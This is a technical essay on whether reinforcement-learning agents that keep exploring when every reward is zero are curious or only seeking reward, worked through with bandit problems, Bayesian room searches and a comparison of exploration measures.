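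How long it continues depends on the alternatives. If another action reliably gives a reward of 0.1, a greedy agent switches after 22 unrewarded trials, when its estimate for the old action, 0.9ⁿ, first falls below 0.1. If the other action is worth exactly 0, the greedy agent never switches, because 0.9ⁿ approaches zero without reaching it. The second case applies when no action is rewarded during the test, so a learner with no tendency to explore could repeat its old routine indefinitely.

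Unlearning is slower still for actions that come early in a sequence. Suppose the agent walks from the hall to room 2 and collects its reward there. Its estimate for the hall depends on its estimate for the room, so the update for the hall is

V(hall) ← V(hall) + α(γV(room) − V(hall))

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the hall's value starts at 0.9 and the room's at 1. After ten unrewarded trips, the room's value has fallen to 0.35, but the hall's is still about 0.66 because each update to it used a value for the room that was still too high. In a long search, the agent may therefore keep making the first moves well after it has stopped making the last ones.

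Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and zero reward can have little effect on agents trained this way. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, multiplies each update by the return, so if every return is zero, the weights don't change even while the learning algorithm is running. More common methods compare the return with a value estimate and make an action less likely when the return falls short. With the numbers above, the shortfalls are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they never total more than 10 however long the test runs. Once the estimate is near zero, the updates nearly stop, and whatever remains of the habit stays. In the thread's example, the other lever starts giving reward after the swap, so the network has something new to learn, but a zero-reward test has no replacement reward.

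The one-step rule leaves out the length of training. An estimate that starts at 0 and receives a reward of 1 on every trial reaches 0.99997 after 100 trials. Another 1,900 trials can hardly raise it, so the habit should fade just as fast after 2,000 trials as after 100. Animals, however, are slower to give up an action that is no longer rewarded if they have been trained for a long time.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, reproduced this effect with an agent made of two recurrent networks. The control network chooses the actions and learns to earn reward. The default network learns to imitate it, while noise on its weights keeps it simple. The agent as a whole maximises

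expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + departure of the control policy from the default)

where λ sets how much the two penalties count. The default network thus ends up holding the agent's habits, and the control network pays a price whenever it departs from them.

The simulation went as follows.

1. The agent chose between pressing a lever, which paid 1 half of the time, and "leisure", which always paid 0.1. This phase lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials.
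2. For the next 750 trials the lever never paid. In the omission version, leisure now paid 0.1 half of the time and 1.1 the other half, so every press also meant missing a possible bonus. In the contingency-degradation version, leisure went on paying 0.1.
3. The researchers measured how likely the agent still was to press the lever at the end.

In the contingency-degradation results, the longer the agent had trained with reward, the more it persisted in its habit after the reward stopped. The control network could adjust quickly after short training, but after long training the default network had copied the habit, and the penalty for departing from it made the control network slower to adjust. Removing the default network weakened the effect, which supports this explanation.

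(The paper's main text describes contingency degradation differently, as reward that keeps arriving whatever the agent does. The version in the methods is closer to a zero-reward test, although leisure still pays a little.)

Moskovitz and colleagues used tiny networks with two actions, and they wanted to reproduce the qualitative pattern in animal behaviour, not predict what large agents would do. Pressing a lever also isn't exploration, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the habit is. If training had rewarded "open the next unopened door", the same agent would keep opening doors after the reward stopped, and it would open more of them the longer it had trained. An experimenter who saw only the test would probably mistake this habit for curiosity.

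In another of their simulations, the agent walked to one of two goals in a small grid, and a cue indicated the current goal. Both networks received the cue, but the default network learned to ignore it. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always headed for the goal that had been more common in training. An agent can therefore receive an input without using it. The same could happen with a reward input, especially if the reward was so predictable in training that the agent had nothing to learn from it. Such an agent would be no more able to detect the zeros than one without the input.

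### Agents whose bonus still runs

While the bonus runs, the agent's reward is the weighted sum

r = r_ext + β · r_int

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Fixing r_ext at zero leaves β · r_int. If the agent is still learning, its estimates decline toward the value of the bonus rather than toward zero. With a steady bonus of 0.2 and the same starting value and learning rate as before, the estimate after ten trials is 0.48 instead of 0.35, and it never falls below 0.2. A novelty bonus usually isn't steady, since it shrinks as places become familiar, but until then the agent is in an environment that pays it to explore. Calling this a zero-reward test is accurate only from the experimenter's side.

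Designers sometimes include bonuses without thinking of them as curiosity. Wang and colleagues, like many others, trained with an entropy bonus, which favours less predictable choices and keeps a policy from settling too early. Reward competes with this bonus while it is available. Once the reward is gone and the value estimates have faded, the entropy bonus may be the only thing still changing the weights, and it makes the agent increasingly random. On a measure of coverage, this could look like a growing drive to explore.

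If the policy is frozen, a bonus that was used only in training has no further effect, even if the program still computes it. The bonus matters only if it helps to choose actions, as it does in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which another answer in the discussion thread cites. When AlphaGo searches through possible moves, it picks the move a that maximises Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where Q is the estimated value of the move and u is an exploration bonus. Because the bonus is part of the search procedure, it still applies when the network's weights are frozen. If every move had the same estimated value, u alone would decide which to examine next. AlphaGo explores simulated positions rather than the real board, but a robot could choose its actual movements by the same formula, and it would then keep exploring with frozen weights and no reward.

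### Does an agent trained on reward want reward?

The zero-reward test assumes that an agent trained only on extrinsic reward would stop exploring once it noticed the zeros. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen computations about rubbish and bins. The robot may later find out about the button, but training has given it no particular reason to care.

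Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so an obvious objection is that it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, seeking goals and seeking red objects.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without the reward. A zero-reward test presents the second option. If Turner is right, we should expect many trained agents to continue the task, including any searching it involves, because training strengthened the searching itself. We would not need an intrinsic reward or a desire for information to explain their persistence.

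Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without building a model of the environment. The recurrent network in the discussion-thread reply was meant as a counterexample within that limit. REINFORCE has no model of the environment and doesn't represent reward as a goal, but the network it trains can track which lever gives reward and switch when the rewards change. According to the reply, a method that doesn't pursue reward can therefore produce an agent that does. On this view, algorithms can't be sharply divided into those that produce reward-seekers and those that don't, since the result also depends on the environment and the amount of training.

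The lever example shows that a frozen agent can respond to reward, and Wang and colleagues' experiments support this. The example doesn't show that the agent is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. With two levers, the only task is to get reward, so the agent never has to choose between reward and a separate task. The same answer also describes a one-line rule that could replace the whole network and would respond to zeros without having any goals: keep the current lever if past rewards add up to more than five, otherwise switch.

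An agent that stops exploring when its reward input goes to zero might therefore be following a rule of this kind, learned because giving up after enough zeros led to more reward in training. Its stopping would show that the zeros affected its behavior, but not that it had been exploring to get reward.

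## What would an agent that seeks only reward do when every reward is zero?

An agent that seeks only extrinsic reward may still explore when every reward is zero, even if it registers and remembers every zero. In two simple problems where we can calculate what such an agent does, it tries every available option. The zero-reward test ought to work best on this agent, but the test relies on the assumption that the agent would stop exploring.

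### Three arms that never pay

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and otherwise gives 0. The pairs of levers that Wang and colleagues used for training were bandits.

Suppose there are three arms, A, B and C, and the agent starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every payout probability equally likely. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give the agent's estimate for an arm after s successes and f failures:

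estimate = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

An untried arm therefore has an estimate of 1/2. If the experimenter fixes the reward at zero, every pull fails, and an arm's estimate after f failures is 1/(2 + f). A greedy agent that breaks ties by choosing the earliest letter behaves as follows.

| Pull | Arm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
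| 3 | C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent rotates through the arms indefinitely. After 30 pulls it has tried each arm ten times, even though it places no value on information. It switches only because each failure makes the arm it just tried look worse than the others.

An even simpler agent follows the win-stay, lose-shift rule. It keeps no estimates. It repeats an action that was rewarded and moves to the next one after a failure, so when every pull fails it also produces A, B, C, A, B, C.

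A third agent seeks only an exploration bonus. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the standard count-based bonus as η/N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken an action and η sets the size of the bonus. With this bonus, the agent always pulls the arm it has tried least, which again gives A, B, C, A, B, C. All three agents have identical records, so no measure of coverage or variety can distinguish them.

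The greedy agent rotates through the arms because its starting estimate of 1/2 is too high for arms that never give a reward, and each failed pull lowers its estimate for that arm. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a greedy agent without a prior, which estimates an arm's value as the average reward it has received from that arm. If one arm fails on its first pull and another gives a reward, this agent never tries the failed arm again. With two arms that give a reward 90% and 10% of the time, it gets stuck on the worse arm in at least 1% of runs, since the better arm fails on its first pull with probability 0.1 and the worse arm gives a reward on its first pull with probability 0.1.

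When every reward is zero, every arm's average is 0 once the agent has tried them all, so the tie-breaking rule determines which arm it pulls next. An agent that picks the first of several tied options will pull arm A every time, and one that picks at random will keep switching among the arms. An experimenter might describe the first agent as apathetic and the second as curious, even though they differ only in how they break ties.

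Greedy agents also explore outside contrived cases. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) reports that greedy algorithms can outperform many algorithms that explore deliberately, because a large number of arms gives them "free exploration".

### An arm that used to pay

The agents look alike only because the three arms have the same history. Suppose instead that the experimenter makes each agent pull A eight times before the zeros begin, and A gives a reward on seven of those pulls. Each agent's estimate for A is then 8/10, and it falls to 8/(10 + f) after f further failures.

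The greedy agent stays with A until the seventh failure. After six failures, its estimate for A is 8/16, which ties with the untried arms, and after seven it is 8/17. The count-based agent leaves at once, because it has pulled A eight times and the others not at all. It does not return to A until it has pulled B and C eight times each. The lose-shift agent leaves after one failure, but it returns to A on every third pull.

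An early departure doesn't necessarily indicate curiosity, because a far-sighted reward seeker may also leave early. Unlike the greedy agent, which is short-sighted, it considers what it could earn later if B turned out to be good.

The exact solution for the far-sighted agent uses the Gittins index. As Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index*, the index compares each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. A bandit arm's index is the guaranteed reward per pull that the agent would find as attractive as having the arm available. An agent that always pulls the arm with the highest index maximises its expected discounted reward.

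Villar and colleagues list the index for a discount factor of 0.99. An untried arm has an index of 0.8699, although the agent expects it to give a reward only half the time. The index is higher because the agent can keep pulling the arm for a long time if it is good and drop it if it is bad. An arm with five wins and one loss has an index of 0.8857, so the agent starts there. One more failure lowers that index to 0.8184, and the agent switches to an untried arm. A greedy agent with the same history would stay until the fifth failure.

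How early a reward seeker leaves an arm depends on how much it values future reward. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, calculated indices for three smaller discount factors. Their indices imply that an agent would leave an arm with four wins and one loss for an untried arm at the following times. A discount factor of 0 corresponds to the greedy agent.

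| Discount factor | The agent leaves after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 further failures |
| 0.5 | 3 further failures |
| 0.75 | 2 further failures |
| 0.9 | 1 further failure |

None of these agents has any curiosity, so an experimenter can't conclude much from an agent leaving early without knowing how far ahead it looks.

The high index of an untried arm resembles an exploration bonus, and the resemblance can be exact. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that, when beliefs are described by a mean and a variance, a sufficiently patient agent's Gittins index is equivalent to a Bayesian upper confidence bound, which is the highest value the arm could plausibly have. Designers often give agents this optimism deliberately. Caron and colleagues point out that some early count-based algorithms guaranteed it by adding a bonus proportional to 1/√N. So a preference for little-tried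 options can come from either a bonus or the patient pursuit of reward.

We learn more from when the agent returns to A than from when it leaves. With five wins and one loss on A and a discount factor of 0.99, the far-sighted agent's first five pulls are A, B, C, A, A. After B and C have failed once each, their indices are 0.7005, while A's is still 0.8184 because of its earlier wins, so the agent returns to A. A count-based agent with the same history would avoid A for twelve pulls.

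In the long run, the greedy agent with seven early wins on A pulls A eight times as often as it pulls either B or C, because this ratio keeps its three estimates level. Even after hundreds of zeros, 80% of its pulls go to A, whereas the count-based agent's share approaches a third. This assumes that the greedy agent believes payout probabilities never change. If it had seen arms get worse during training, it would discount the old wins sooner and behave more like the count-based agent.

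Some goals defined purely by reward even require endless exploration. Villar and colleagues discuss rules for minimising average regret, the gap per pull between the reward the best arm would have given and the reward the agent got. The agent must try every arm infinitely often for this gap to shrink to zero whatever the reward probabilities, because it can never be certain that a bad-looking arm was not just unlucky. An agent following such a rule would never stop sampling, even if every reward were zero.

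### Twenty rooms and perhaps a goal

In the bandit, an option becomes less attractive after it fails. When an agent searches for a hidden object, a failure can also make the remaining options more attractive.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyses a search for a letter that is probably in one of eight desk drawers but may not be in the desk at all. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk, but more likely that it is in the next drawer.

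The same calculation applies to an agent in a building with 20 rooms. Suppose it learned in training that a building contains one goal with probability 0.9, equally likely to be in any room, and otherwise none. Each room then holds the goal with probability 0.9/20 = 0.045. The chance that the agent finds nothing in k rooms is 1 − 0.045k. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next room holds the goal, given k empty ones, is

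pₖ = 0.045 / (1 − 0.045k)

| Empty rooms so far | Chance that the next room holds the goal | Chance that there is a goal at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0.138 | 0.69 |
| 19 | 0.310 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

After 19 rooms without reward, the next room is thus about seven times as likely to contain one as the first room was. A greedy agent opens all 20, for 100% coverage, because an unopened room always has some chance of a reward and a room found empty has none. It also has a reason to speed up as the zeros accumulate, so to an observer it would seem undeterred by the lack of reward.

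However, whether a reward seeker keeps searching depends partly on what it learned about buildings in training. If it believes that each room independently has a 0.045 chance of containing a goal, the chance for the next room stays at 0.045 however many empty rooms it finds. If it instead believes that some buildings are rich in goals and others poor, with every proportion equally likely, each empty room makes a poor building more likely, and the chance for the next room falls to 1/(2 + k) after k empty rooms. With a value of 1 for a goal and −0.06 for opening a door, an agent with this second belief that looks only one door ahead would give up after 15 empty rooms.

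### Planning to learn

With a penalty of 0.06 per door, whether the agent searches for a single goal depends on how far ahead it looks. The first room offers a 0.045 chance of a reward of 1, which is worth less than the penalty, so an agent that considers one door at a time stays in the hall. An agent that considers the whole search expects to open 11.45 rooms, for a total penalty of about 0.69 and a 0.9 chance of the reward. Its expected gain is about 0.21, so it starts searching.

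The general form of this calculation is the Bayes-adaptive decision problem. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so the problem treats its beliefs as part of its situation. Beck and colleagues call the combination of a physical state s and a belief b a hyperstate. At each step:

1. The agent takes an action. Its expected reward is the average over all the environments it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.
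2. It observes the new state and the actual reward.
3. It updates b by Bayes' rule, which puts it in a new hyperstate.

The optimal policy maximises expected total reward over this whole process, including the effect of each action on what the agent will know later. For the 20 rooms, if we ignore discounting and let the agent stop whenever it likes, the value of having found k rooms empty is

Vₖ = max{0, −c + pₖ + (1 − pₖ)Vₖ₊₁}, with V₂₀ = 0

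where c is the cost of opening a door. With c = 0.06, working backwards from the last room gives V₀ ≈ 0.21 and V₁₀ ≈ 0.44. After ten failures, the agent's prospects are about twice as good as when it started, because it has already paid for the unlucky part of the search.

The equation has no term for curiosity. The agent will give up reward to learn something only if what it learns may bring in more reward later. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or lose 5 by crawling to a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being a better food source. If it cares enough about the future, it should check the bush, since it loses the 5 only once but could eat there for the rest of its life. If it cares mostly about the next meal, it should stay on the weed.

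Beck and colleagues point out that optimal exploration increases with the horizon (the number of steps left), because the agent has more time to use what it finds. Calculating the optimal policy is intractable in all but the simplest problems, but networks trained on reward can approximate it. Rentschler and Roberts, among others, have trained such networks to explore without a bonus.

The zero-reward test has a problem at the end of the search, once the agent is certain that every reward will be zero whatever it does. All actions then have the same value, so any behaviour is optimal for a reward seeker, including opening the same 20 doors until the experiment ends. The claim that the agent seeks only reward gives no prediction at this point unless moving is penalised. If the experimenter also removes the penalty, as a literal reading of "every reward is zero" requires, a reward seeker has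 no reason to stop.

### Where curiosity and reward seeking come apart

To distinguish curiosity from reward seeking, an experimenter needs situations in which a curious agent would value the information but a reward seeker would gain no reward from it, or less than it would give up to get it.

The clearest case is useless information, such as the changing pictures in the six-room building's cupboard. Looking must have some drawback, because otherwise a reward seeker would be indifferent between looking and not looking. With a drawback, a reward seeker ignores the pictures, and a curious agent looks only if its curiosity bonus outweighs the drawback. The information must also be useless as far as the agent can tell. If the cupboard had sometimes held the goal in training, looking inside would be an ordinary search for the goal.

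Suppose the agent has searched all 20 rooms, remembers that they were empty, and knows that goals don't move. A reward seeker has no reason to go back. A count-based agent does, because its bonus for a room shrinks with each visit but never reaches zero. After ten visits, it is still a tenth of the original. But Caron and colleagues proved that bonuses for information gain, which reward the agent for becoming less uncertain about how its environment works, fade to zero once the agent is sure enough. An agent that wants only to learn would therefore also stop exploring a familiar building, which makes it hard to distinguish from a reward seeker there.

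A better comparison uses rooms that the agent has never entered but knows to contain no goal. If rooms with red doors never held a reward in training, a reward seeker won't enter a new one, while either kind of curious agent has a reason to, provided that the rooms differ in ways it can't predict from outside.

On the last step of a lifetime, the agent can't use anything it learns. Suppose it knows that one arm pays 53% of the time, and it has a uniform prior for another arm that it has never tried. With two pulls left, a reward seeker should try the unknown arm. If it pays, the agent pulls it again with an estimate of 2/3, and if it fails, the agent goes back to the known arm. The expected total is

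0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.53 ≈ 1.10

compared with 1.06 for pulling the known arm twice. With one pull left, the choice is between 0.53 and 0.5, so the reward seeker takes the known arm. A curious agent whose bonus for trying something new exceeds 0.03 still picks the unknown one. This works only if the agent knows how much time is left, as the agents in one of Lidayan and colleagues' bandit experiments did, because they observed the number of remaining pulls. It also doesn't carry over to the hidden goal, where the last unopened room is the best bet for an immediate reward as well as the most informative choice.

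An agent that seeks only reward will also give up reward for information, sometimes quite a lot, so doing this does not by itself show curiosity. In the Pandora's box problem, which Scully and Terenin use to introduce the Gittins index, an agent can give up reward to open boxes and then keeps the contents of one. In their example, it already has a box worth 10. One closed box contains 14 or 0 with equal probability, and another contains 18 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. Opening either closed box reduces the agent's reward by 1.

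Opening the closed boxes is worthwhile even though they are worth only 7 and 3.6 on average. The agent can still take the 10 afterward, so the contents can only help it. Its best plan is to start with the box whose prize is less likely, even though that box is probably empty, and to open the other if the first is empty. This gives an expected total of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with the likelier prize. An optimal reward seeker is therefore willing to give up reward to open two boxes in a row.

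An agent that seeks only reward gives up no more reward for information than the information is worth. If an agent that already has 10 opens the box containing 14 or 0, it gains 4 half of the time, so if that were the only closed box, a reward seeker would give up to 2 to open it. An agent that gives up 2.5 either values the information itself or has miscalculated. A reward seeker gives up nothing to open a box that can't contain more than 9, because the contents can't change its choice.

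The table below compares the agents on five of these cases. Each agent has a perfect memory and believes that payout probabilities and goals stay fixed, and each bonus is large enough to outweigh a small loss of reward.

| Agent | Three untried arms, all failing | Arm A paid 7 times out of 8, then every pull fails | All 20 rooms seen and empty | Useless but learnable information that costs a step | Last pull: known arm (0.53) or untried arm |
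|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy reward seeker | Rotates | Stays with A until the seventh failure, then keeps returning | Stops if moving has a cost; otherwise no prediction | Ignores it | Known arm |
| Far-sighted reward seeker | Rotates | May leave A early, but soon returns | Stops if moving has a cost; otherwise no prediction | Ignores it | Known arm |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Rotates | Leaves A after one failure and returns every third pull | Keeps changing rooms | Treats it as one more option to try after a failure | Depends only on whether the previous pull paid |
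| Count-based bonus seeker | Rotates | Leaves A at once and stays away for 16 pulls | Keeps visiting the least-visited rooms | Looks, less often as it becomes familiar | Untried arm |
| Information-gain bonus seeker | Rotates | Leaves A at once | Stops if moving has a cost; otherwise no prediction | Looks until it has learned it | Untried arm |
| Random policy | Tries all arms in no fixed order | Ignores the history | Keeps wandering | Looks by chance | Either arm |

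## How is exploration measured when there is no score?

Researchers usually judge how well an agent explores by its return, assuming it must search well to find much reward. Return can't measure exploration in the zero-reward test, because every agent's return is zero however much of the environment it searches.

Return is an unreliable measure of exploration even when the environment gives rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on a curiosity bonus alone and then looked at their game scores. They called the score "just a proxy for pure exploration", because a game may reward things unrelated to what a curious agent investigates. In one of their environments, a simulated ant on a racetrack, the standard reward is the distance the ant covers along the track. A curious ant can walk in any direction, so this reward doesn't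 measure how much it explores.

Experimenters therefore have to score the behaviour itself. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree.

### Five measures

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of reachable states that the agent has visited. It counts a state visited once the same as a state visited a hundred times. Coverage can also rise for reasons unrelated to curiosity. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), expert demonstrators who had only partial information about a task covered more of the state space than those with full information, because they had to make up for what they couldn't see.

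Visitation entropy also takes account of how evenly the agent spreads its time:

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. An agent that never moves scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among n states scores log₂ n. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *SUN*. In their three small grid environments, every method they tried reached full coverage, but entropy differed substantially. Lower entropy doesn't always mean worse exploration. An agent controlling a pendulum has to swing repeatedly through the ordinary positions to build up the momentum to reach the unusual ones. The entropy of Yang and colleagues' own agent fell in this task.

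Switching rate is the share of steps on which the agent changes what it is doing. For a record of T rooms visited or levers pulled,

switching rate = number of changes / (T − 1)

Measuring the switching rate doesn't require a list of reachable states. But a greedy agent that rotates through three failing arms has the highest possible switching rate, even though it places no value on information.

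Information gain is the amount by which experience reduces uncertainty:

information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

Exploration can be measured by how much information an agent gains. If a notice could show any of eight equally likely symbols, reading it once gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and reading it again gives no more. Experimenters can't easily read a trained network's beliefs, so they calculate how much an ideal observer would have learned from the same experience. The result depends on what they assume the observer knew at the start.

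Empowerment is the influence that the agent's actions can have on what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, S′ is the next state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the next state reveals about the action. If an agent can choose among four doors that lead to four different rooms, its empowerment is 2 bits. If every action leaves the agent in place, its empowerment is 0.

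### Two walks through six rooms

Suppose the six rooms connect directly, so that an agent can stay where it is or go to any other room in one step. The exception is room 6, whose door locks behind anyone who enters. Two agents already know what is in rooms 1 to 5. Room 6 contains a notice with one of eight equally likely symbols. The agents produce these records:

- Patrol: 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4
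- Sweep: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6

| Measure | Patrol | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67% | 100% |
| Visitation entropy | 2.00 bits | 1.95 bits |
| Switching rate | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Average empowerment | 2.58 bits | 1.08 bits |

The sweeping agent visited every room and learned the only new fact in the building, but the patrolling agent scores higher on entropy, switching rate and empowerment. The lock on room 6 is the only reason for those higher scores. An experimenter who picked a measure after seeing the records could present either agent as the better explorer. The sweeping agent's information gain also doesn't show that it was looking for information, since it may just have a habit of entering rooms in order.

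### Scoring agents after the fact

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from recordings of agents' whole training. They used three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a Minecraft task that rewards chopping wood. One of their seven agents acted at random, one did nothing, and a third, PPO, learned from task reward alone. The other four used two curiosity methods, ICM and RND, each with and without task reward. They left the two ICM agents out of Minecraft because it was slower to simulate, leaving 26 agent-game pairs.

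They shrank every frame to 8 × 8 grey pixels with four brightness levels and treated frames that became identical as the same state. They computed each measure from counts of how often each action led from one state to another. They also measured similarity to human play by taking all the distinct images that either the agent or human players saw and calculating the share that both saw.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
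|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

All three measures correlate more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Entropy and information gain correlate at 0.95, so in these data they are almost the same measure. These correlations pool all 26 pairs. Each game has at most seven agents, too few for statistical significance. In Montezuma's Revenge, the correlations with task reward are between 0 and 0.19. The agent that does nothing comes last on every measure, which probably raises the pooled correlations.

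For a zero-reward test, the individual scores are more relevant than the correlations. In Breakout, the PPO and RND agents' entropy scores were too close to tell which agent had been trained with a curiosity bonus. The PPO agent, which never had one, reached 15.1 (in natural-log units), and the RND agent, trained on both curiosity and task reward, reached 15.0.

In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy and the highest information gain of all five agents, ahead of the one trained on curiosity alone. Its entropy was 16.2, and the maximum for 12 million frames is about 16.3, so nearly every frame it saw counted as a new state. Matusch and colleagues suspect this is because turning the camera at random produces many different images.

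Defining a state more carefully helps with this. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues recorded adults and children playing Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, with no goal or visible score. They defined a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and any improvement in the player's condition, such as health or food. They also ignored steps that only moved the player. People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, but information gain was not related to achievements. The study estimated information gain from how often a player had tried each action in each state, so a player could get a high estimate by trying many actions that had no effect.

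### What could the agent earn from what it has found?

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, score exploration by the best return obtainable from what the agent has found:

exploration gap = R\* − R_found

R\* is the highest possible return, and R_found is the return a perfect planner would get using only what the agent discovered. The agent itself may earn less than R_found, and the difference is its exploitation gap.

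In their worked example, the highest possible return is 15. The agent takes a route it knows is worth 9, which leaves an exploration gap of 6. It then tries an unfamiliar path and earns only 3, but its discoveries now allow a return of 12. The exploration gap has therefore halved to 3, even though the agent's return fell.

Grams and colleagues applied this to language models, mostly from 2024, that were told to explore a grid of rooms. The rooms contained balls worth 1 to 10 points, and an agent could collect at most three balls per episode.

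| Agent | Return | Coverage | Best return from what it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 | 58% | 15.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.9 | 67% | 16.1 |
| Random walk | 3.1 | 69% | 14.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered less of the grid than the random walk, and what it found was only slightly more valuable. Its return was about four times as high, so return overstates how well it explored.

As defined, the exploration gap can't distinguish between agents in a zero-reward test. R\* and R_found are both zero, so every agent has a gap of zero, including one that never moves.

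An experimenter can still measure exploration by choosing rewards afterwards. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out a strict version of this idea, in which an algorithm first explores without reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it collected. The fewer episodes it needs to do this reliably, the better it explores.

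For the two walks, the experimenter could pick a room at random after the run, assign it a reward of 1, and check whether the agent's record includes a way to get there. The patrolling agent would score 0.67 on average and the sweeping agent 1, the same as their coverage. If the reward were instead for naming the symbol in room 6, the patrolling agent would have a one in eight chance of getting it. So the repaired measure works, but the result depends on which rewards the experimenter invents.

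### Could one agent's history stand in for another's?

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, propose a criterion that needs no rewards. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone could use A's history to imitate the histories B would have had. The imitator may use random numbers and let A collect data for longer. Without knowing which possible world A is in, the imitator must match the probabilities of B's histories in every possible world, to any desired accuracy. A is strictly better if A's history can be used to imitate B's in this way but B's can't be used to imitate A's.

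They illustrate this with a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice:

- If it inspects, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The display is off from then on.
- If it plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours. The button determines the digit and a fair coin toss determines the colour.

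The agent knows how the display works from the start, and it observes the alarm in both modes.

An imitator with the inspecting agent's history can reproduce what a playing agent would have seen by tossing coins for the colours and copying the alarm record. Given the playing agent's history instead, it can only guess what inspection would have revealed, because the alarm may be about to ring or may never ring, however long it has been silent. Inspecting is therefore strictly better, yet several common intrinsic rewards favour playing.

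A count-based bonus gives the agent 1/√(n + 1) for an observation it has seen n times before. With the display off, the agent sees almost nothing but the same blank signal, so the bonus shrinks. Over 100 observations, the paper's bounds put the total bonus at no more than 20.6 for inspecting and at least 25.2 for pressing one button repeatedly in play mode. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection when the agent has at least 64 observations to collect.

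**Surprise** is one bit for each observation of the display, however long the agent has been watching, because the colour is chosen at random from two equally likely options. It is zero when the display is off.

The agent's **empowerment** is one bit while the display is on, because its choice of button determines the digit, and zero while the display is off.

An agent rewarded for information gain does inspect if it has a finite horizon or discounts later rewards. With unlimited time and no discounting, inspecting and playing yield equal total information gain, because an agent that keeps playing and hears nothing gradually becomes convinced that the alarm will never ring. If the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, a strictly better explorer always has higher total information gain. Visitation entropy doesn't guarantee this ranking.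 In a separate three-state example, every policy that maximises it moves to a random state that reveals nothing and stays there.

Movement and variety are therefore poor evidence that an agent is seeking information. The better explorer of the alarm machine takes one informative look and from then on sees only a blank display, so an observer would probably call it inactive. But if the agent didn't know how the display worked, it could learn something by playing, at least for a while.

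The criterion is more useful for checking other measures than for scoring a trained network. It requires a list of possible worlds, and it can leave two policies unranked if each learns something the other doesn't. Viteri and colleagues construct a numerical score consistent with the criterion, but they show that no algorithm can compute it in general.

### The noisy-TV problem

The noisy-TV problem is an agent's attraction to observations that are unpredictable but uninformative, like the television in the hall. Hou, An and Du (2025) explain it in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* by distinguishing uncertainty that more data can reduce from randomness that it can't. Prediction error includes both, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting reward in front of the television after it has nothing left to learn there.

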